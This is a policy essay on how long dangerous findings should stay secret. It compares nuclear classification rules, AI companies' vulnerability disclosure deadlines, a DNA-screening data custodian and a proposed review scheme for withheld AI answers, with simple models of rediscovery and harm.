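The secret was already getting out while the case was in court. A researcher found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison published a letter on the same subject by a computer programmer who had studied the bomb as a hobby. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine printed Morland's article in November. No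 higher court ever decided whether the government may ban the publication of information that a private citizen has pieced together from public sources.

Hydrogen bombs were as dangerous after September 1979 as before, but suppressing one article no longer did much to reduce the danger. That year the Energy Department declassified the general principle and kept the engineering details secret. This was sensible, because a country that knows the principle still has years of difficult work ahead. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a bomb, although a country that had used it would have no reason to admit it.

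A secret can lose its value without being published, because others can work it out. By 1968 five countries had tested hydrogen bombs, so the principle was plainly within reach of a capable national programme. In the mid-1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an ordinary atomic bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. Secrecy about the basic ideas was clearly a weaker barrier than it looked, although neither example involved a terrorist group and the physicists didn't have to obtain plutonium or build anything.

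Under Part 1045, a leak doesn't declassify Restricted Data, but if it is credible or authoritative enough, the department has to consider declassification. People with access must not comment on what has appeared, even though anyone can read it, because a comment could reveal which material is accurate. If ten websites describe ten different designs, an official who confirms one of them saves a bomb maker from testing the other nine. The department can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if their selection and arrangement reveal something dangerous.

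### High fences around narrow areas

In the 1990s the Energy Department tried to separate the information that would help a bomb maker from its other secrets. Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's energy secretary, began releasing large amounts of information in December 1993, including the existence of 204 unannounced nuclear tests. In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning that the department should guard a small amount of critical information more strictly and release much of the rest. Department experts then reviewed classification policy subject by subject.

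The two lists in part 1045 follow the same idea, with test dates on one and detailed designs on the other. The reviewers could separate them because they asked how a particular fact would help somebody make a weapon. The date of a 1965 test is information about nuclear weapons, but it is little use to a bomb maker.

Secret weapons information turns up in files that could otherwise be released. The mistaken releases that led to the page-by-page Kyl-Lott checks happened as the department was opening its files. Congress also required the energy secretary to report newly discovered mistakes every quarter, under the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*. A narrow definition of what is secret lets officials release more, but they may still have to read everything to find the secret parts. The French archivists had to read 840 boxes to find their 194 documents.

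### Cheaper equipment and better defences

Knowing how to make a weapon is useful only to someone who can also get the materials and equipment. As these become cheaper, more people can use the same information, so an old secret can become more dangerous.

Uranium enrichment is an example. The Manhattan Project abandoned the centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the kind of uranium needed for bombs, and used other methods that required enormous plants. Scientists in the Soviet Union, including captured Germans and Austrians, later developed a much simpler centrifuge. One of them, Gernot Zippe, reproduced it at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. The US government classified this work in 1960, when some of Zippe's results were already public.

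Centrifuges need far less electricity than the early American plants and fit into buildings that are easier to hide. This put enrichment within reach of poorer countries. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An official reviewing centrifuge research in 1945 might reasonably have considered it a record of a failed method. Automatic release after 25 years would have made that research public when the subject had become much more sensitive, although the physics had not changed.

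Defences can reduce the danger, but those against nuclear weapons are limited, and none works like a vaccine or a software patch. The best protection is to control plutonium and enriched uranium, because a bomb can't be built from a design without one of them. Congress recognised this in the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids sharing Restricted Data with other countries, apart from authorised exceptions, until effective international safeguards exist against the destructive use of atomic energy. That condition dates from 1954 and still hasn't been met. Safeguards can also break down after a government has published the information, so before releasing a secret because of a new defence, officials need to ask how long the defence will last.

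The Energy Department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, which gives it a regular chance to notice such changes. Nearly every design would still work, so reviewers also need to ask who could build it with today's equipment and whether those people could already get the same information elsewhere.

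## AI findings now withheld with a release date or condition

AI companies keep some findings secret for a limited time. Most of these findings are software flaws. A time limit suits them much better than it suits bomb designs because users can install a fix. The companies set the limits themselves, following customs that security researchers developed before AI could find flaws.

### The 90-day deadline

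A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maintainer, the company or group of volunteers responsible for fixing it. The disclosure window is the time between that report and the publication of the details. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let the maintainer decide how long the window lasted. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

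Google's Project Zero adopted a deadline of 90 days, after which it published the details of a flaw even if there was no patch. When the rest of the company adopted the same deadline, Google (2015) called 90 days a middle course. CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to flaws, allowed 45 days, Yahoo allowed 90, and ZDI, another disclosure programme, allowed 120. The number was a compromise between existing deadlines, and nobody had derived it from how long a flaw stays secret or how long a patch takes to write.

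The deadline still worked well. By July 2025 Project Zero had applied it to 2,131 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 95.5 percent of them in time, counting short extensions. Project Zero published the other 95 without a patch. One company responded 40 percent faster over seven years. There was no comparison group, but the earlier delays were much longer.

The deadline is credible because the finder has the details and can publish them without anyone's consent. In the classification system, by contrast, the agency that wants a secret kept usually also decides whether to release it. Google can make exceptions to the deadline, and the team lists them publicly. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts five in 12 years. The longest lasted 216 days and covered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

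The obvious objection is that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Project Zero used to reply that its reports usually described only one of several flaws an attacker would need, and that anyone skilled enough to find the others would not need the report. AI has weakened that reply. In *Policy and Disclosure*, which explains the team's latest rules, Silvanovich (2026) accepts that language models now help attackers find and exploit flaws faster.

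Under those rules, which took effect on 13 November 2026, Project Zero publishes on day 90 whether or not the maintainer has issued a patch. Previously it published 30 days after a patch, so a flaw fixed on day 20 became public on day 50. The same flaw now stays secret 40 days longer, but the latest possible publication date has moved from day 120 to day 90. The team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. It no longer has time to negotiate with each maintainer over whether a flaw counts as fixed, and a set date makes that unnecessary.

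### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, and in closed software when it has authorisation. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the maintainer 90 days before publication if Anthropic reports the flaw before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, the limit will be 30 days if the severity is critical or high and 45 days for the rest.

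A patch can end the period early, but Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install it. If Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 4 January 2027 and no patch appears, the details are due on 3 February. If the maintainer issues a patch on 20 January, the full technical details are due on 19 February. The policy distinguishes "details" from "full technical details" without defining either, so it isn't clear how much the public would learn when the patch comes out.

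The maintainer can ask for 14 more days if it is making progress on a fix. This extension is well designed because it is short and depends on work that Anthropic can check. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days, with a possible seven more. If the maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but the original deadline still applies.

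The other exceptions are much looser and have no maximum length. Anthropic may change a deadline for a compelling security reason, events beyond its control or an exceptionally complex fix. It will also negotiate a timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and flaws that require a change to a technical standard, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

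Maintainers can also influence the deadline by disputing the severity, because Anthropic generally accepts their assessment. From 2027, a maintainer who persuades Anthropic that a high-severity flaw is only medium will gain 15 days. This is a problem because maintainers benefit from a lower rating. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines, since attackers are no more likely to discover a serious flaw than a minor one. That is true, but a serious flaw does more harm once discovered, so it is reasonable to want it fixed sooner.

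A maintainer who disagrees with Anthropic can't appeal to anyone else. The outside coordinator helps when a maintainer doesn't respond, but it doesn't rule on disputes. The policy also gives no role to the people who run the software. A hospital, for example, might want an earlier warning or more time to prepare before the flaw is published, but it doesn't know that the flaw exists.

### OpenAI's open-ended policy

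OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states that the company does "not commit to strict publication timelines" and usually publishes a flaw only with the maintainer's explicit consent. The company may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, the maintainer can't be reached or isn't acting diligently, the law requires it, or disclosure is essential to protect users or the public interest.

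OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure policy, like the American marking "Originating Agency's Determination Required", keeps information secret until somebody chooses to release it. OpenAI called this approach friendly to developers in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), and expected its models to find more complex flaws, which could take longer to fix. But Google had abandoned a similar arrangement because it led to long delays.

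| | Google's Project Zero | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 90 days | 30 days if critical or high, otherwise 45 | None |
| Wait after a patch before full details | None; the original date applies | 45 days | 30 days | Not specified |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | May publish at once |
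| Who decides on more time | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The open-ended policy may not last. In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in widely used software, after two months of work on flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Maintainers would first confirm the flaw and develop a fix, then give a few affected organisations a head start, involve governments and inform a wider group before releasing the patch. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI is asking maintainers and researchers how long disclosure windows should be.

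The proposal focuses more on who learns the secret first. OpenAI would consider each organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs to act and its ability to keep the information safe. Maintainers would make the final decision. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected organisations in this way, because it has seen this lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

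OpenAI's 2025 policy expressly gives no one any rights. OpenAI may publish a flaw even if the maintainer refuses consent, and a user who thinks a flaw has stayed secret too long has no formal way to object.

### Committing to a secret without revealing it

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is keeping to its deadlines, because they don't know which flaws it has found. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a ledger of hash commitments. A hash function turns a document of any length into a string of fixed length (512 bits for SHA-3-512, the function Anthropic uses). The same document always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to recover the document from the string or to find a second document that produces it.

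Anthropic writes up each finding in a standard format and puts a hash of the write-up on the ledger. The write-up includes the affected project, the flaw's location and severity ratings, and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* describes how the public entry changes over time.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the date of the commitment |
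| After it sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project, the type of flaw and normally the original write-up |
| If Anthropic withdraws the finding before publication | Only the hash and the date, with the entry struck through |

At the third stage, anyone can download the write-up, compute its hash and compare it with the one on the ledger. If the hashes match, Anthropic had written exactly that text by the time the hash appeared, so it could not have exaggerated the finding or changed its severity rating afterwards.

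A match doesn't prove that the finding is correct. It doesn't fully prove the date either, because the commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. To confirm the date, someone outside the company would need to have saved a copy of the ledger. Anthropic makes such copies more useful by publishing a hash of the data behind each dated version of the page.

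Outsiders also can't learn from the hashes about findings that Anthropic never put on the ledger. Anthropic may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, because someone already knew about the flaw, or because an edit produced a new hash and a new entry. If it does so before publication, outsiders can't tell why or connect the old entry to any replacement. An inspector with access to the write-ups could check a sample.

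A hash also protects a secret only if the contents are hard to guess. Anthropic's write-ups are long and detailed enough to be hard to guess. But if a laboratory published the hash of a document containing only "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. The laboratory could prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before hashing it.

Project Zero uses a simpler register, which lists the maintainer, the product and the report date soon after it reports a flaw, so anyone can work out when the deadline will pass. Anthropic's entries conceal the product, which gives attackers less of a hint about where to look. But the fields it describes for the second stage don't include the report date, from which the deadline runs. Publishing that date would reveal almost nothing about the flaw and would make the deadline much easier to check.

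### The count on 2 November 2026

The dashboard that Anthropic published on 2 November 2026 listed these totals for the previous 12 months.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after the firms' review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, without that review | 3,225 |
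| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The ledger had 7,349 entries, 2,262 more than the number of reported flaws. The difference includes flaws that Anthropic planned to report, duplicates, and withdrawn findings. More than 30,000 of the possible flaws had no entry. Many of those may be false alarms, although the outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed.

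The most important gap is between the 6,009 findings the firms had confirmed and the 1,862 Anthropic had reported after their review. Some of the remaining 4,147 were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix. But Anthropic acknowledges that many were real flaws it had not yet reported because it lacked the capacity. No deadline applies to these, because the time limit starts only when the maintainer receives a report. American agencies' unscheduled records fall outside the 25-year rule in much the same way.

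Only 12 percent of the reported flaws had a known patch. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may not have heard about every patch, so the figure doesn't show that maintainers ignored the rest. A better measure would be the share of flaws that maintainers fixed within 90 days, counting only reports at least that old.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by mid-2026, according to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. By November, maintainers had had about three months or more to deal with them. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, only about 39 percent of the group had a patch. The true maximum is a little higher, because Anthropic has since removed some duplicates from its totals, but it is still far below the 95.5 percent that Project Zero achieved.

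### Deadlines that passed without publication

Garrity also found ten ledger entries more than 90 days old but still secret, and another 168 that would reach 90 days within a month. This didn't prove that Anthropic had broken its policy, because it may have granted 14-day extensions or used one of the looser exceptions. But the ledger had barely changed in the three weeks since its launch, and only 27 of its findings were public, all of them patched.

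By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 entries from CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, up from 14 when Garrity looked. One of the added entries was a flaw from the programme's original announcement that he had noticed was missing.

When it announced its shorter deadlines on 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published reports on some critical and high-severity flaws by the deadline in its policy. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, until mid-December at the earliest, before it would publish the reports. Anthropic did not say how many reports were overdue or why it had held them back.

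Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Clinton and Bush likewise postponed the first automatic declassification deadline when agencies weren't ready. Anthropic at least announced the delay publicly and set a new date, but it decided for itself that the delay was acceptable. Its next few dashboards should show whether it keeps to the new date, and would be more useful if they included the number of overdue reports and the reason for each extension.

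The shorter deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, and the company did not say which deadline applies to these. This could become important if more maintainers choose to receive unreviewed findings.

### Whether 90 days is too long or too short

Anthropic and Google both justify shorter deadlines by the risk of rediscovery, where someone else finds the same flaw independently. Secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. If several people are running similar AI models on the same code, the flaw may not stay secret for 90 days.

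The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes two cases in which several people found the same or a similar flaw. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Another researcher agreed to keep a flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system, secret for five days, but others who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. The security company Wiz also independently found the PHP flaws that OpenAI worked on in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

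These cases show that rediscovery happens, but not how often. Anthropic says it is seeing a higher rate but has not published a figure. It could help settle the question by reporting what share of its findings others had already reported and, for the rest, how long it took someone else to find the same flaw after Claude did.

Some people doubt that AI makes rediscovery easy. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) passes on a colleague's objection that public AI services are slow and expensive. On this view, saying that anyone could find a flaw with the same model is like saying that anyone could find it with enough time and money. The objection weakens as models get cheaper, but it is still a reason not to assume that attackers already know about every flaw one model finds.

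The case against shorter deadlines is that maintainers can't keep up. Google consulted the companies to which it sends the most reports, and they feared a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also thought developers might fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a serious flaw without a deadline, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Silvanovich gives these concerns as the reason for cutting the period in stages.

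Rediscovery alone doesn't settle how long the deadline should be. Suppose attackers independently find 10 percent of the remaining secret flaws each month. If maintainers patched 100 flaws on day 90, attackers would find about 27 of them before the patch (100 − 100 × 0.9³). With a 30-day deadline, attackers would find only ten in the first month, but on day 30 they would also learn about every flaw that was still unpatched. If maintainers had patched *x* of the 100 by then, attackers would know about 100 − 0.9*x* flaws before there was a patch, which is fewer than 27 only if *x* is greater than 81.

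The 10 percent rate is invented, and the calculation ignores how long users remain exposed and what they can do to protect themselves after publication. But it shows that a shorter deadline reduces the number of exposed flaws only if it makes most maintainers work faster. Project Zero's record suggests that large companies might do so. The maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports appear much less able to, so the same 30-day deadline could be reasonable for a large company and too short for three volunteers.

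Secrecy can slow these volunteers down. Stanley coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects and wrote in April 2026 that their procedures were "bursting at the seams". Handling so many reports privately was causing accidental leaks. He considered making some reports public on arrival so that more people could help fix the flaws. Early publication would make sense for a flaw that many people are likely to find anyway, but would be reckless for one that is hard to find and easy to exploit.

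Anthropic tries to reduce the burden on maintainers by including a suggested patch where it can and agreeing on a pace before it sends a project many reports. But pacing means that Anthropic waits to report some flaws. If maintainers can fix only ten flaws a month, a shorter deadline may lead Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and no deadline covers the wait before a report is sent. A limit counted from the date of discovery would expose this delay, though Anthropic would need enough reviewers to meet it.

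Google and Anthropic also disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch. Silvanovich concludes that doing so creates a false sense of secrecy, while Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing them. Anand used a language model to turn a set of published patches into a working attack in 30 minutes. The wait therefore probably does little against a capable attacker who studies the patch, but it may stop less skilled ones from copying a finished explanation. Against either group, installing patches faster would help users more than keeping the explanation secret.

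### DNA screening data held by a custodian

Dangerous biological findings rarely have a fix as effective as a software patch, but one AI project had a partial one. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to detect orders for the genes of toxins and other dangerous proteins. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce altered versions of these proteins whose genes the software often missed. Before publishing, the researchers worked with screening providers to improve the software, which then caught many more of the altered versions, but not all of them.

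The researchers withheld the most sensitive data and code and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Scientists who want access must explain who they are and what they plan to do, and a committee of experts reviews their requests. This system is close to what Paul Keim proposed after the botulinum case.

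Controlled access reduces the harm done by a long secret. A company that improves screening software can test it on the withheld data, whereas secrecy about the botulinum toxin delayed work on treatments. Microsoft gave the custodian, IBBIS, an endowment to pay for the work, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Congress made no such provision for the Kennedy assassination records.

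The rule for ending the secrecy is much less developed. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, but Microsoft's announcement of the scheme doesn't say who decides when that has happened, and it sets no date for a review. Better screening would reduce the risk, but someone could still order from a company that doesn't screen. Without a scheduled review, the material could stay restricted just because nobody checked whether it still needed to be. The announcement also describes no appeal for scientists the committee turns down.

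### An attack on a signature scheme nobody used

A disclosure window makes less sense when a flawed system has no users. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July 2026, described an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so there was no patch for users to install and little for an attacker to gain.

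The attack took a Claude model working with one researcher 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Other well-funded groups could have done the same work, so a long period of secrecy might not have kept the weakness from them. During that period, experts would also have spent more time assessing a scheme with a serious weakness. If the government had adopted HAWK before the attack was published, publication would have been more dangerous because there would have been real signatures to attack. For a system still under review, a sensible deadline for publication is therefore well before anyone decides to adopt it.

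Anthropic's vulnerability policy covers flaws in open-source and closed software, but it doesn't clearly apply to a mathematical weakness in a proposed standard. The standard's designers therefore can't rely on the policy for a fixed period to check an attack privately, and it doesn't provide anyone outside the company whom they could ask for more time.

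## Designing limits for AI findings whose danger may not fade

Disclosure windows suit software because users can usually install a fix. Suppose a company's staff screen every answer its AI system gives to scientific questions before the user sees it. They withhold one that describes a general method of killing large numbers of people with equipment that many laboratories own. There is no patch or antidote, and nobody knows whether there ever will be.

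American secrecy law barely covers this case, so covering it fully would require a new law. The president's classification rules mostly exclude private discoveries, patent secrecy orders apply only when somebody seeks a patent, and the method isn't nuclear, so it isn't Restricted Data.

Secrecy is also incomplete from the start, because the user already knows the question. If the company replies that the answer is too dangerous to share, the user learns that a dangerous answer exists. The company should therefore send the same short notice whenever it withholds an answer, whether the reason is mass harm, a factual error or someone's private data.

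### What should happen if nobody acts

Automatic release is the only default that guarantees an end to secrecy. Agencies renew nearly all patent secrecy orders, and they would probably be even more cautious with a method of mass killing. A fixed date also makes people prepare. A government that knew the method would become public in 2037 would have ten years to develop treatments or restrict the equipment it requires. Without a date, it could keep postponing that work while others found the method themselves.

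But ten years of work may produce no defence. When Google publishes an unpatched flaw, the maintainer can still patch it, but nobody can withdraw a published method of mass killing. One wrong release could do more harm than thousands of unnecessary renewals.

The opposite default is permanent closure. The method may work as well in 2077 as in 2027, and each review gives more people a reason to read it and gives a panel another chance to release it by mistake. If each review had a 1 percent chance of a mistaken release, 30 annual reviews would have a 26 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰). Six reviews, one every five years, would have about a 6 percent chance.

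Permanent closure assumes that the first decision was right and will stay right. The scientists who withheld the botulinum toxin sequence thought no treatment worked, but the government's stockpile probably already contained one. If nobody has to review the decision, a mistake like that may never be corrected.

Automatic review lets officials use new evidence and keeps every option open, but reviews tend to end in renewal. That doesn't prove the reviewers are careless. For example, the US government has a process for deciding whether to tell software companies about flaws that its spies could exploit. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if other people rarely rediscover such flaws, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose them.

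For a hazard this serious, the best default is automatic review, with the answer kept secret until someone decides to release it. The company's own right to hold and use the answer should lapse on the review date, so that it can't gain by delaying. If it hadn't made its case by then, it would have to hand every copy to an independent custodian, and the method would still not become public.

### A simple model of the harm from release

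The following model is only an illustration. Let *H* be the harm that release would do while nobody else knows the method. Others rediscover it at a yearly rate *r*, so the chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Assume that release adds no harm once someone else has found it. Meanwhile attackers' means grow at a rate *g*, for example because equipment gets cheaper, and this multiplies the harm by e^(*gt*). The expected added harm of release after *t* years is therefore:

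*H* × e^(−*rt*) × e^(*gt*) = *H*·e^((*g*−*r*)*t*)

| Rediscovery rate *r* | Growth in attackers' means *g* | Added harm after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 37% of *H* | 14% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 128% | 165% | 349% |

Waiting to release a finding helps only if others rediscover the method faster than attackers gain the means to use it. In the last row, release becomes more dangerous every year, as it did for centrifuge research between 1945 and the 1970s.

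The release date also depends on the benefits of release, which the formula leaves out. With the rates in the first row, the added harm falls to the level of the benefit after about 12 years if *H* is ten times the benefit (ln 10 ÷ 0.2), and after about 35 years if *H* is 1,000 times the benefit.

The percentages also average over two situations. After ten years in the first row, there is an 86 percent chance that someone else knows the method and releasing it adds no harm. In the remaining 14 percent of cases, nobody else knows it and release does its full harm. A panel that published the method because the expected harm had fallen to 14 percent would be taking a one-in-seven chance of causing all of that harm. It should first try to find out whether anyone else knows the method.

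The weakest assumption is that one rediscovery makes release harmless. If a second laboratory finds the method and keeps it secret, publication would still reveal it to attackers. The rate *r* should therefore count only rediscoveries that make the method available to attackers.

The model also leaves out new defences, which would make release less harmful, and the harm secrecy does by keeping people from working on those defences. It treats *r* and *g* as separate and constant, although better AI would probably help people both find the method and carry it out.

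### How fast people rediscover software flaws

Researchers have estimated rediscovery rates from real software flaws, but the estimates differ widely. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. That corresponds to an *r* between 0.16 and 0.22.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, got a much lower figure from a private group's 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Other people had found about 5.7 percent of the flaws after one year and 40 percent after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. If they had kept finding 5.7 percent of the remaining flaws each year, they would have found 56 percent after 14 years.

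One likely reason for the difference is that people find the easy flaws first. A dangerous method that nobody has rediscovered in ten years is probably one of the hard ones, so assuming a constant *r* would make late release look safer than it is. The choice of period also matters, as Herr and Ablon (2017) warned when presenting the RAND results in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*.

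AI has since made duplicate discoveries much more common. Software developer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, used to receive two or three reports a week and now receives five to ten a day. He says the list now gets duplicates every day, which had never happened before. Greg KH (2026) writes in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups report the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, warned people who find a bug with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

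These accounts come from a field where many people run similar tools on the same public code. Far fewer people will ask an AI system how to cause mass deaths, and most public systems should refuse to answer. The rate for the withheld method could therefore be much lower than for software flaws, and testing it is the only way to learn more.

### Testing whether public models can find the method

A cleared team could give publicly available AI models the question behind a withheld finding, without the answer, and record how often they reach the method. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used this design on published machine-learning research. It gave AI agents a research question but withheld the original experiments and conclusions, then checked the agents' claims against the published ones. Even the best agents had limited success, and their results varied a lot between runs, so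 a single attempt would be weak evidence of whether public models can reach a dangerous finding.

The wording of the question matters because it can contain a hint. The security company AISLE found that openly available models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had found with its Mythos model, but AISLE's researchers had shown those models the sections of code that contained the flaws (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Testers of the withheld method should start with broad questions that an attacker might ask and end with the original user's exact wording.

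They should also score whether a proposed solution works separately from whether it matches the known one, as *AInstein* (2025) does for machine-learning problems. An equally deadly alternative would matter as much as an exact match, because keeping the original method secret would no longer protect anyone.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, show why testers need to control what a model can look up. They gave seven AI agents 40 mathematical problems solved in 2026. Without access to outside sources, no agent solved more than seven. With the live web, one solved 27, but the agents' successes nearly always came from fetching the published solution. For the withheld method, the offline test would measure whether a model can work it out, and the online test could reveal that parts of it have leaked. Yao and colleagues also exclude problems that related models had solved. Testers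 should likewise exclude the company's later models, which might have learned the answer in training.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. The agents in *OpenFrontiers* often stopped working on hard problems before their time ran out, and a determined attacker could make them try again. If a model fails all 300 attempts, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 1 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Even if the chance were only 0.1 percent, 1,000 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing the method at least once, although the attacker would still have to recognise it among the wrong answers.

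Rediscovery can also be quick. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a test in which Google's AI system took two days to explain how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the main discovery of a separate study that had not yet completed peer review. The researchers gave Co-Scientist minimal background information, though they had already chosen the right question.

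The tests must not spread the method. Sending the question to a commercial model would reveal it to another company, so testers should mainly use models they can download and run on isolated computers. They should remove the models' safeguards, since an attacker could do the same. Any successful run creates a new copy of the method, which the custodian must protect or destroy.

It is safer to measure rediscovery with harmless findings. The company could choose 50 harmless answers of similar difficulty that the same system gave in the same month, keep them private for a year and count how many of them others publish. If others published ten, *r* would be about 0.22. The rate for the dangerous method might still differ, because different people would be looking for it.

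*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way for outside developers to check whether their models can correctly answer a dangerous question without showing the developers the answer. Experts write questions and publish them with hashes of the answers. A developer hashes its model's answer in the same way and looks for a match. The hash function is deliberately slow, at around one hash a minute on one processor core, to discourage guessing.

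The Hashmarks protocol works for a narrow answer that is hard to guess, such as the standard name of an obscure chemical. But one processor core could check a list of 100,000 names in 69 days, and 1,000 cores could do it in under two hours. A general method has no single correct wording to hash, and splitting it into short questions would let attackers confirm each step. The questions themselves may also be dangerous, and the protocol can't detect when a model withholds answers it could give. Hashmarks would therefore be safer as a private test among vetted laboratories.

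### Releasing only part of the finding

The company could tell defenders what to look for without describing the method. It might tell hospitals which symptoms to report and suppliers which orders to question. Each warning is also a clue, since a supplier asked to watch for three materials may work out what they make together. The warning would reveal less if it listed 30 materials, only three of which mattered.

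*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) argues that defensive work should accompany a period of secrecy. The precedent it recommends following is Anthropic's decision to give Mythos first to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious software flaws before wider release. For biology, the paper proposes that each embargo begin with a written account of the dangerous capability, the evidence needed for release and the authority that will decide, and end with a public account of what changed. It argues that the 30 days in a June 2026 White House order on early government access to AI models is far too short a guide for biology.

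Like any event-based release, such an embargo also needs a date on which someone must reconsider both the secrecy and the condition, in case nobody can develop a treatment.

Another option is tiered access, which lets people with a good reason see more than the public can. Two proposals from 2026 and RAND's work on publication decisions set out detailed rules for this.

| | Biosecurity data levels | NTI's managed access | RAND's publication framework |
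|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | New data on pathogens that could train dangerous AI models | AI tools for biology | Results of biosecurity research |
| Choices | Five levels, the lowest with no restrictions | Four risk levels, with stricter checks on users who want the whole model | Publish, remove the dangerous parts, share with selected people, or don't do the research |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |
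| Later review | A board regularly revisits the rules | Experts revisit the framework and risk levels | None after the project ends |
| Appeal | To an independent body | None in the recommendations | None; outside experts only advise |

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes the data levels because a model's abilities depend partly on its training data. The strictest level covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or better evade immunity. Researchers would get decisions within a guaranteed time. But revisiting the rules does not mean reviewing each dataset, so a dataset could stay restricted for decades if nobody changed its category.

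The proposal does include one event-based release, under which officials would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that officials may not know an outbreak is significant in its first weeks, when scientists most need to share data. A temporary exception that any public health agency could trigger would reduce the resulting delay.

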